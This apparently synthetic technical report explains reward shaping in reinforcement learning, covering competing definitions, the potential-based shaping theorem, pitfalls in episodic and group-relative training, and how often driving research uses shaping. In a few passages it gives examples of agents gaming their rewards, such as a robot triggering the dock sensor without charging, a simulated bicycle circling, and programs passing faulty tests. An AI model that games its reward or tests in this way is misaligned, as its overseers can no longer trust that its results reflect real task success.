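# Reward shaping in deployed reinforcement learning: how common it is and how much is acceptable

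## What reward shaping is and what counts as shaping

Reinforcement learning trains a machine learning system by trial and error, using numerical rewards. The system acts, a program or a person scores what happens, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, walking robots, controllers for industrial plants and, more recently, language models. Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards or penalties to the reward for the result the designer wants, in order to steer how the system reaches that result. The name comes from animal training, where a trainer who wants a dog to fetch slippers first rewards it for walking to the closet, then for picking the slippers up, and only later for the whole errand.

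Researchers use the term "reward shaping" in several ways, so we have to settle what it covers before we can determine whether deployed systems depend on it. The differences are easiest to see on a task small enough to work through by hand.

### One small task

A warehouse robot, for example, might have to cross a six-by-six grid of squares from one corner to a charging dock in the opposite corner. The *state* is the robot's situation, which here is the square it stands on. The *actions* are moves north, south, east and west; a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A table with 36 rows, one per square, is enough to store the policy for this grid, but larger tasks usually need a neural network. After each move, the training program produces a number called the *reward*.

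Training maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards over one attempt:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, counting from zero, and γ (gamma), the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the designer gives 1 for arriving at the dock and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. The shortest route takes ten moves and earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A route of fourteen moves earns 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, so the discount alone makes the shorter route better. For the same kind of task, Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, instead give +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for landing on any other square. With that reward and no discounting, the ten-move route earns +1 and the fourteen-move route earns −3.

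A reward that comes only on arrival is a *sparse reward*, and it can make learning slow. An untrained policy moves more or less at random. If each attempt ends after ten moves, the minimum needed to reach the dock, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves and 252 of them succeed, or about one in 4,200. Until one does, every attempt has the same return of zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for ranking one move above another. On a floor of eleven squares by eleven, with twenty moves allowed, the odds drop to about one in six million. A longer time limit improves the odds of arriving but creates a problem that researchers call credit assignment. After a successful attempt of two hundred moves, a single reward at the end does not show which moves helped.

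A *dense reward* distinguishes intermediate steps or degrees of success. A tenth of a point for every move that brings the robot closer to the dock would be dense, and the robot could learn from even its first random move. The −1 per square in the example from Ibrahim and colleagues is frequent but not dense. The robot receives it at nearly every step, but it is the same on every square except the dock, so it doesn't indicate which way the dock is.

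The same terms apply to language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy as the model itself. When only the finished answer earns a reward, every token before the last one gets zero, which is the sparsest possible signal. Designers can make the signal denser by rewarding each step of the reasoning, or denser still by rewarding each token.

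### The formula, and the reward that nobody wrote down

The usual formal statement goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A designer who wants a policy for a task with reward R trains instead on

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the state that follows, and F the shaping reward. For the warehouse robot, R might be 1 on arrival, and F might be +0.1 for each move closer to the dock and −0.1 for each move away. The robot trains on the sum, while the designer still cares about R alone. An arbitrary F can change which policy is best; Ng and colleagues are known mainly for identifying a form of F that never does.

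The formula is useful only if someone has written R down, which is trivial for some tasks. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, says that there is usually an "obvious natural reward" for any problem, such as winning or losing in games and profit in finance. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, likewise describe shaping as an artificial increment to the "native task rewards", which assumes the task already has its own rewards.

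Many tasks, including driving, have no agreed reward function R to compare a training reward with. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a complete reward for driving would have to measure: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The designer would then have to weigh these against each other on behalf of passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians, who differ from place to place. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and treats any reward function as only an observation about what its designer wants. A designer writes it with certain training situations in mind, and it may fail to express those wants in others, such as on a kind of terrain that never came up.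 On that view, even a carefully written R is only evidence about the true reward.

### Strict, behavioural and loose usage

In the **strict** usage, shaping means adding a term F to a stated reward R. This definition is exact enough to use in proofs, but it makes the classification depend on how the reward is written down. Suppose two engineers train identical robots on the same reward values. One writes arrival as R and closeness as F, while the other writes a single function that returns the sum. The two robots will learn the same behaviour, but only the first engineer has used shaping in the strict sense.

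Ibrahim and colleagues at one point define shaping even more narrowly, as changing the reward to speed up learning "without altering the optimal policy", which would exclude every bonus that does alter it. On the next page they define it as adding incentives or penalties to guide learning, without that condition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper about reward functions that language models write for other learning systems, avoids this inconsistency by calling its bonuses and stagnation penalties heuristic rewards and distinguishing them from shaping methods that carry a guarantee.

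The **behavioural** usage comes from Knox and colleagues, who needed a definition that would work on published driving rewards that did not separate R from F. They write that shaping exists if the reward includes "guidance on behavior that deviates from only measuring desired outcomes". They draw on a rule that two standard textbooks share, and shorten it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". By this test, a penalty for changing lanes is shaping, because staying in lane is only a means to arriving safely and quickly, and sometimes the wrong one, such as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A penalty for hitting the pedestrian is not shaping, because avoiding a collision is itself a desired outcome.

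The behavioural usage requires a judgement about what people want from the system, but not a written R. Knox and colleagues admit that classifying a reward this way is subjective, and that the boundary is unclear when nobody has supplied the true objective. They argue that some terms are still clearly shaping or clearly not, and their lane-keeping examples support this.

In the **loose** usage, shaping covers any reward that gives more information than whether the agent succeeded. Few papers define the word this way, but some surveys apply it nearly as widely. The families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include intrinsic motivation (rewards for novelty or curiosity), advice from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network learns from people's preferences to score outputs. If all of these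 count as shaping, most reward design outside board games does too.

### The usages on hard cases

One of the cases below needs a definition first. Reinforcement learning on a language model normally starts from a model that already writes competent text, and designers often penalise the new model for drifting away from it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalty is

β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

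where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the answers that the new model produces, the logarithm is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hence the name *KL penalty*. The average is zero when the two models agree and positive when they differ. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the logarithm is about 0.69, and with β = 0.05 the answer loses about 0.035 of reward. The penalty splits into one term per token, and Pan and colleagues accordingly class KL-penalised objectives among token-level rewards.

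| Reward term | Strict: an F added to a stated R? | Behavioural: guidance beyond measuring the result? | Loose: more than success or failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for getting closer to the goal | Yes, if the stated R is arrival | Yes; closeness is a means | Yes |
| Collision penalty | Only if the stated R leaves collisions out | No; a collision is itself an unwanted result | Yes |
| Energy penalty | Only if the stated R leaves energy out | No, at the price the operator pays; yes, if its purpose is to smooth the motion or steady the training | Yes |
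| Answer-length penalty | Yes, if the stated R is correctness | No, so far as users pay or wait for the extra text; yes, if its purpose is to steer how the model reasons | Yes |
| Format reward (for example, for putting the final answer in a marked place) | Yes, if the stated R is correctness | No, if a user or another program needs the format; yes, if it prescribes a way of working | Yes |
| Fraction of tests passed by a computer program | No, if the fraction is the stated R; yes, if R is passing all of them and the fraction is an extra | No, if a partly working program has some value; otherwise the partial credit is a hint | Yes |
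| KL penalty | Yes in form, but it falls outside the 1999 definition, because it depends on the policy's own probabilities | Mostly yes; users do not ask for closeness to an earlier model | Yes |
| Learned reward model | No; its score stands in for an R that nobody wrote | No, where it scores the result; yes, where it scores the manner | Yes |

Every entry in the last column is the same, so the loose usage does not distinguish a penalty for running people over from a bonus for driving in the middle of the lane. The strict column depends on what someone wrote in a design document, which outsiders seldom see. Only the behavioural column depends on facts about the task, and it also has the most conditions.

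Some of those conditions are open to argument. The KL penalty looks like guidance because users don't value similarity to the starting model for its own sake, but a designer could defend it as a crude stand-in for qualities they do value. The starting model already has readable sentences and general knowledge, for example, and the reward for correct answers measures neither. Knox and colleagues discuss a similar idea in robotics, a penalty on a policy's overall impact on its surroundings, which other researchers proposed for cases where the designer cannot list everything that matters. They accept the motive but warn that the penalty shares potential problems with shaping. The same judgment applies to the KL penalty, which may protect real results but does so by restricting the means, and will sometimes prevent a change that users would have liked.

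The fraction of tests passed is hard to classify as a reward. Code that passes nine tests out of ten may be nearly finished or worthless, depending on what the tenth test checks. The fraction therefore measures partial success in some projects, but in others it is a shaping reward that only encourages progress toward working code.

### Costs that somebody really bears

The collision and energy rows show that a reward can have many terms without containing any shaping. If the warehouse owner pays for electricity, its cost belongs in the objective, and a reward that omits it doesn't fully describe what the owner wants.

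Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a fuel penalty could discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a crash, which would make it no better than a penalty on changing lanes, which can also interfere with safety. They reply that fuel cost is a true part of driving's objective, and that trading one true part of the objective against another can raise the total value if the weights are right. Avoiding a collision is worth so much more than a little fuel that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would hardly affect the number of collisions. A shaping term, such as the lane-change penalty, is not part of the total value, so an optimiser can raise it while the total falls.

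Numbers for the warehouse make the difference plain. Let a completed trip be worth $2.00 and a collision cost $500.

- The direct route uses 5 cents of energy and has one chance in 1,000 of a collision, an expected cost of 50 cents. Its net value is $1.45.
- A detour uses 8 cents of energy and has one chance in 10,000 of a collision, an expected cost of 5 cents. Its net value is $1.87.

Training on these costs leads the robot to take the detour, which uses more energy but leaves the owner 42 cents better off per trip. Now the designer adds a bonus for keeping to the middle of the aisle, as a hint about tidy driving. The bonus is 60 cents on the direct route and 10 cents on the detour, which brings the totals to $2.05 and $1.97. Training now leads the robot to take the direct route, and the owner loses the 42 cents per trip even though the reward has gone up.

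Whether a term counts as shaping also depends on its weight. Suppose a designer penalises energy use at ten times its price because the robot then moves more gently. One tenth of the penalty reflects the cost of the energy, and the other nine tenths are guidance. If the factor of ten is a typo, the designer has misstated the objective rather than shaped the reward. Double counting distorts the objective in a similar way. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills, so that a dented bumper counts twice.

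Leaving terms out is no safer. A driving reward that counts progress but not passenger comfort may produce a car that accelerates and brakes harshly. Having fewer terms therefore doesn't make a reward better. A signal for success alone is the right objective for chess, but for driving it omits most of what people care about.

### Aids that leave the reward alone

Designers have other ways to get a system past the slow start, and they often combine them with shaping. In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against putting advice into the reward. Knox and colleagues report that the two suggest it is better to put the advice into the policy that training starts from, or into the first estimates of how good each situation is.

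A *good starting policy* raises the odds of early success. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began from a network trained to predict the moves of human experts. It then continued with reinforcement learning on an unshaped reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end of the game.

Designers usually give a system a head start by training it to imitate *demonstrations*, or recorded examples, before reinforcement learning begins. This use of demonstrations doesn't change the reward, but a bonus for resembling the demonstrator during reinforcement learning is a shaping term.

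A *curriculum* changes the order of the tasks but not the reward, so it is not shaping. The warehouse robot can begin one square from the dock, where one random move in four succeeds, and start further back as it improves, with a reward of 1 for arrival throughout. Changing the reward on a schedule is shaping, even if the change is temporary. Knox and colleagues rightly use the term for a car whose collision penalty starts small, so that the car does not learn merely to stay parked, and rises to its true weight as the driving improves.

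*Value estimates* are the learner's forecasts of the return from each state. Many algorithms compare the return an attempt earned with the forecast and reinforce the actions that did better than expected. The forecasts make learning less noisy and do not change what counts as success. However, the distinction between shaping and other aids is not always clear. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several algorithms, one kind of shaping, which rewards changes in a score assigned to states, leads to the same learning updates as adding that score to the initial value estimates. A designer can therefore give the same advice through the reward or the forecasts, and for a broad class of policies an observer could not tell the two learners apart.

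Discounting is a borderline case. It leaves each reward unchanged but changes their sum, so it can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues treat the undiscounted sum as the right objective for a drive that ends, but observe that nearly all the papers they reviewed discounted anyway, because it helps current algorithms learn. Discounting is not strictly shaping under any of the three usages, but it is used for the same reason and carries some of the same risk.

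### Bad proxies and rewards for means

Discussions of badly behaved systems often fail to distinguish two faults. With a *bad proxy*, the designer rewards the result but measures it poorly. With a *reward for means*, the designer rewards something other than the result, hoping the result will follow.

Suppose the charging dock registers an arrival whenever something presses its contact plate. A robot that learns to push a box onto the plate from a distance receives full reward and never charges. The reward is given only for arrival, so it contains no shaping, and the fault lies in the sensor. With the bonus for keeping to the middle of the aisle, the fault lies in the reward itself, which favours the wrong route even when the robot's position is accurate to the millimetre.

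A faulty reward term is a bad proxy if the owner would want more of what it refers to for its own sake, supposing it were measured perfectly. Otherwise, the term is a reward for means. Measuring arrival perfectly would fix the first robot, but measuring distance from the aisle's centre line perfectly would not help the second. A bad proxy calls for a better sensor, a corrected answer key or more thorough tests, while a reward for means calls for removing the term, fading it out, or putting it into a form that cannot change which policy is best.

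A reward for a language model can be a bad proxy for the goal, or it can reward a means to that goal. A mathematics reward that compares the final answer with a key is a bad proxy wherever the key is wrong, and a coding reward based on tests is a bad proxy wherever a faulty program can pass them. A bonus for every sentence in which the model says it is checking its work rewards a means. Both faults can occur together, as when a reward model has learned from human judges to favour answers that look laborious. Effort is only a means, and how laborious an answer looks is a poor measure of it.

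The two problems are easy to confuse because in both the reward rises while the result gets worse. Both fall under Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But an argument against shaping has to rest on cases where the reward is for means rather than ends. A system that cheats on its tests is not evidence that shaping is dangerous, because removing every shaping term would not have stopped the cheating.

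### What "production" means

A system is in production if it serves users or operates equipment as part of ordinary business. Examples include a language model that the public can use, a controller that runs a cooling plant, and a robot that works in a customer's warehouse. A policy that exists only in a simulator doesn't count, and neither does a robot that ran once in a laboratory for a paper.

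Reward is used mostly in training and may play no part after release. A warehouse robot, for example, can follow its finished policy without anyone scoring its moves. A production system therefore uses shaping if the reward included shaping terms during its training, whether in simulation, on the equipment or on a company's servers. The effects of those terms remain in the policy even if the terms are no longer in use.

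Evidence about the rewards used in deployed systems is hard to find, because companies describe those rewards only partly or not at all, and the rewards researchers publish are for systems that never leave the laboratory. The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined came from research publications, so they are direct evidence of how researchers design rewards but only indirect evidence of what any car on the road learned from. Most of these papers left out some details, and Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors for them.

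Whether shaping is universal in production depends on the usage. Under the loose usage, it is nearly universal by definition, because only systems trained on bare success or failure are excluded. Even a reward term for a warehouse's electricity bill counts as shaping. Under the strict usage, the question has no answer for many systems, because nobody wrote down an R from which to separate an F. Only the behavioural usage requires examining actual systems, term by term, with some knowledge of what their users want. Under that usage, a single production system trained on results alone is enough to refute the claim that shaping is universal, but settling the weaker claim that it is common requires examining many more systems.

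## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of a shaping reward that, like the warehouse's aisle bonus, favours the wrong route. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. A year later Ng and colleagues explained the failure and identified the form of shaping that avoids it.

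### Why the bicycle rode in circles

Suppose a bicycle is 50 steps from its goal and earns 10 for arriving. It also earns 1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for each step away. Riding straight there earns 50 + 10 = 60. A circular lap of 20 steps has 10 steps toward the goal and 10 away from it, so the bicycle earns 10 and ends where it began. Six laps earn as much as the straight ride, and each further lap adds 10.

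Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth about 45.6, while circling forever is worth about 52.5 if each lap starts with the half that moves toward the goal.

Subtracting 1 for each step away fixes this. A lap then earns 10 − 10 = 0, and the straight ride still earns 60. This works because the reward now depends only on the change in distance, and any ride that returns to its starting point has a total change of zero.

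### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. It can be any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount used in training. The theorem is that adding this F to any reward R leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was.

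The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards over one attempt. For an attempt of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends cancels. For an attempt of n steps,

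shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the attempt never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state is set before the policy acts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The same sum works from any state along the way, so shaping lowers the expected return from taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), by Φ(s) for every action. Ng and colleagues noted that this holds for every policy, including the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms the result for tasks where the best policy chooses its actions partly at random.

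For the discounted bicycle, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so that Φ(s₀) = −50. The shaping rewards then add up to 50 whether the bicycle rides straight to the goal or circles forever. Riding straight is better because it also earns the arrival reward, worth about 6.1 after discounting.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make an inferior policy come out best, "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too, but adds no guidance.) Without discounting, an inferior policy can come out best because, if F is not a difference of potentials, the shaping may add up to different totals on two routes between the same two states. If the route with the lower total is truly better, but by less than the difference between the totals, shaping reverses the ranking.

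The converse covers all possible environments, so a bonus that isn't based on a potential can still be harmless in a particular task. The aisle bonus, for example, would have been harmless at half its size. But to choose a safe size, the designer would have had to know the detour's true advantage of 42 cents, which isn't necessary when using a potential.

### What happens when an attempt ends

Most training divides experience into attempts that stop when the task ends or time runs out. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then remains in the return, and it depends on the policy because the policy affects where the attempt stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which this reverses the best choice. From one state, an agent can end the task at either of two goals. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a true reward of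 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, and leaving out the part common to both, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly all training uses a higher discount factor.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an attempt stops, even if it stops because of a time limit. That state keeps its usual potential in any attempt that continues past it.

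Under this condition, the bicycle rider gets a shaping reward even for falling over. Suppose, without discounting, that it covers 30 of the 50 steps and then falls. It earns 30 for the steps and another 20 for the fall, which raises the potential from −20 to 0. The total is 50, the same as for a ride that arrives, so potential-based shaping cannot make arriving better than falling. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that any preference for ending at the goal has to come from the original reward.

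Because this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it also leaves faults in the original reward uncorrected. If pushing a box onto the charging dock's contact plate counts as arrival, it still counts after the designer adds a potential.

### A head start for the learner

If the shaping rewards add up to a constant, how can they help? They change when the learner receives information. Wiewiora's proof that such shaping is equivalent to a change in the initial value estimates makes this precise. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every step. For a learner with shaping, the correction is proportional to

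r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the original reward and "max" picks the best-looking action in the next state. Now take a second learner without shaping, whose estimates all start higher by Φ. Its correction is proportional to

r + γ·[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions contain the same terms, so given the same experience, both learners always make the same corrections, and their estimates in any state s differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses actions by comparing their estimates, as almost all do.

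In this setting, potential-based shaping amounts to a first guess about how good each state is. The agent gradually corrects a bad guess through experience. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, and Ng and colleagues suggested building potentials that approximate it. For example, on a grid where moves succeed four times in five, they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

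This kind of shaping can also slow learning. Wiewiora warned that starting estimates below the true values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task, whereas optimistic estimates keep it polynomial when actions have predictable results. Müller and Kudenko tested a perfect potential, the true value of every state, on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. With all estimates starting at 1 or at −1, the learner had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the best one found, so the learner has to try them all, while starting at −1 may lead it to settle on the first mediocre action it tries. Starting at 0.01 solved the problem. They propose shifting the whole potential by a constant that suits the learner's starting estimates, although the shift can create misleading rewards at the end of an attempt.

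### Advice about actions and advice that changes

A potential on states can express "this square is good" but not "turn left here". Wiewiora, with two other colleagues, extended the method in 2003 to potentials on pairs of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum telescopes as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. The shaped estimates are therefore biased against the actions that the advice favours, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

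In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko let the potential, Φₜ, change with time t during training. The shaping terms still cancel, and the best policy stays the same, as long as the rewards for entering and leaving a state use the same value of that state's potential. This shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing different starting estimates, because the potential can change after learning has begun.

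In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues combined the two extensions to try to make any bonus safe. Their algorithm learns a potential alongside the policy, so that the shaping rewards equal the designer's bonus on average. They tested it on a small version of the bicycle problem, a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. A learner that received the bonus directly got worse over time because it had found a loop that kept earning it the bonus. A learner that received the converted bonus reached the goal sooner than one with no bonus.

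According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) and its 2022 successor showed by proof and experiment that the method can change the best policy, despite the claimed guarantee. The error is in the remainder, which Harutyunyan and colleagues took to be the potential's initial value and could therefore set to zero. But a learner partway through training faces the current potential of each action, which is no longer zero and differs between actions. Correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit. The 2020 paper proposes leaving the reward alone and letting the advice bias the choice of actions directly, with a weight that falls to zero.

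### Why engineers seldom use it

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that, despite the guarantee, most shaping in practice consists of simple bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. One exception is *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a system for precise robotic manipulation, which puts its learned estimate of progress into potential form and includes the telescoping proof.

People find it hard to express what they know as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who tries to encourage an action in two states by giving it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other and the learner then repeats it, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, and the encouragement disappears.

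A second difficulty is that discounting can give the reward for a single step the wrong sign, even though the total is right. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal and γ = 0.99, standing still 50 steps from the goal earns 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5. At 200 steps, riding one step away from the goal earns 200 − 0.99 × 201, or about 1. The learner would eventually discover that riding towards the goal is better still, but these rewards mislead it early in training. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential has some version of this flaw, with positive potentials penalising small improvements and negative ones rewarding small steps backwards.

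A further reason is that designers often want a term to change the final behaviour. Someone who adds a reward for an upright posture usually wants the finished robot to stand upright. In potential form, that reward can help the robot discover an upright posture, but it does not affect whether the best policy keeps one.

### The humanoid comparison

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared the two forms on a harder problem than a grid. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds and turning rates, with its arms fixed and ten leg joints controlled. The baseline reward covered speed and turning, with penalties for falls, jerky motion, torque and strain on the joints. They added three terms common in the field, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. One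 version rewarded these terms directly at every step, while the other rewarded only the change in each term.

They ran each version ten times, along with the baseline alone, and judged all three by the baseline reward. Every case reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations, which took about half an hour on one desktop computer.

| | Baseline only | Direct shaping | Potential-based shaping |
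|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline reward at the end | Middle | Slightly lowest | Slightly highest |
| Variance between the ten runs | 2.025 | 1.905 | 0.946 |
| Gait | Legs turned inward; frequent falls in fast turns | Corrected | Corrected |
| Average body height | Not reported | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

The potential form sped up learning only marginally, although earlier studies on grids and other simple systems had reported large gains. Its clearer advantage was that it was easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, and the potential-based terms gave good results over a much wider range than direct shaping did. With direct shaping, high weights led the policy to maximise the shaping term at the expense of running. The reward for an upright body did the most damage, because a running body naturally leans and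 sways.

Direct shaping held the body within half a centimetre of the 0.60-metre target, while the potential form let it settle about four centimetres higher. The potential form did its job if the target was only a hint about how to run, but it failed if the designer needed that height.

The shaping in this experiment was not strictly policy-invariant. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting inside F made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 there while keeping 0.99 for the rest of the training. Some algebra shows how much this matters. In an attempt that doesn't end, the shaping then adds up to

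−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The term in brackets is the reward that direct shaping would give, and it is multiplied by 0.01. The modified form is therefore a true potential term plus direct shaping at one hundredth of the weight. Multiplying the weight by ten raises the direct shaping to only a tenth of the original weight, which probably explains part of the robustness. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and one task, so it supports the claim that potential-based terms are easier to tune in that setting but doesn't establish how they would perform on hardware.

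### Real training stops before the optimum

The theorem compares the policies that learners would reach if they always found the best one. Jeon and colleagues point out that real algorithms do not find the best policy in reasonable time, because their neural networks and exploration are limited. Two runs that have the same best policy but different shaping will generally stop at different policies, and shaping is useful only because of this difference.

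So the guarantee ensures only that shaping won't make circling the best policy. It doesn't ensure that a training run of a given length will end with a good policy, or even with a better one than the same run would have reached without shaping. In practice, a bonus without the guarantee can produce a better robot if it brings a run of feasible length close to good behaviour and distorts the optimum only slightly. Whether designers should still insist on guaranteed forms is part of the question of how much shaping is acceptable.

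### Group-relative training cancels it

Many language models learn by group-relative training, which has no value estimates to give a head start to. The program samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each by how far it beats the group's average. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula for GRPO, the best-known algorithm of this type:

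Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Here Rᵢ is the return of answer i, and its *advantage* Aᵢ determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage.

The following derivation is this report's own. Suppose that γ is 1, that the potential is zero once an answer is complete, and that the whole return is credited to the answer. The shaping rewards for each answer then telescope to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. All answers in the group share that prompt, so every return falls by the same Φ(s₀). The mean falls by that amount too and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages don't change either.

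For example, four answers with outcome rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the prompt's potential is 0.3, the shaped returns are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The mean falls to 0.2, but the standard deviation and the advantages are unchanged. Under these conditions, potential-based shaping can neither distort the training nor speed it up.

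Shaping that breaks one of the conditions can change the best policy. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the model's reasoning as the potential and gives the prompt a score of zero. The finished answer keeps its score, so the shaping adds up to a bonus for that answer's reasoning. The paper presents this as preserving the best policy, but Grześ showed that the best policy can change when the potential is not zero at the end. At the least, the bonus gives more reward to correct answers with higher-scoring reasoning, which a reward for correctness alone does not.

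Crediting each step separately also prevents the cancellation. If a step is credited with all the rewards that follow it, the shaping contributes −Φ(s), where s is the state in which the step began, and by then different answers have reached different states. The potential then acts like a value estimate, so a step from a promising position must be followed by more reward to count as good. If a step is credited only with its own immediate reward, the shaping terms don't telescope.

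Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a version of per-step credit that went badly wrong. Models of up to 8 billion parameters did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. At each step the model predicted what it would observe next, and its shaping reward was a tenth of the change in its prediction score. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, compared with 10 for completing the task. But the program pooled the steps of four attempts, up to 200 in all, and divided by the standard deviation of their rewards. When all four attempts failed, the shaping rewards supplied most of the remaining variation, and the division enlarged them so much that step rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01 would give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1.

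Reducing the shaping weight to a third or a tenth therefore did not help. At all three weights, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing at most 1% of the tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the shaping reward. The potential also depended on the model's own predictions, which the 1999 theorem doesn't cover, as Wang acknowledges, so the experiment doesn't contradict the proof. But it shows that shaping rewards with a small total over an attempt can still do harm when the training algorithm rescales each step separately.

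## How common shaping is in robots, vehicles, games and industry

No one appears to have counted shaping terms across deployed systems. The nearest substitutes are a close reading of research papers on driving, a small survey of how practitioners work, and a large review that grades robots by how far they got beyond the laboratory. The reward functions of individual systems provide some of the missing evidence.

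### Counts from driving research

Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, added six from driving-focused venues, and applied the behavioural test to all 19. They were confident that 13 of the rewards (68%) included shaping and that four did not. The other two arguably did, which would bring the share to 79%.

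In one of the two doubtful cases, the reward penalised distance from the centre of the lane, but it trained only a steering module. Another program chose the lane, so keeping to it was arguably the module's whole job. In the other case, the reward encouraged driving in the right-hand lane whenever it was free, which the law requires in some US states but not others.

Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail and found shaping in eight. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Only two acknowledged shaping the reward, and only one of those described a drawback. Its shaped reward kept the racing cars in the middle of the track instead of on the best line.

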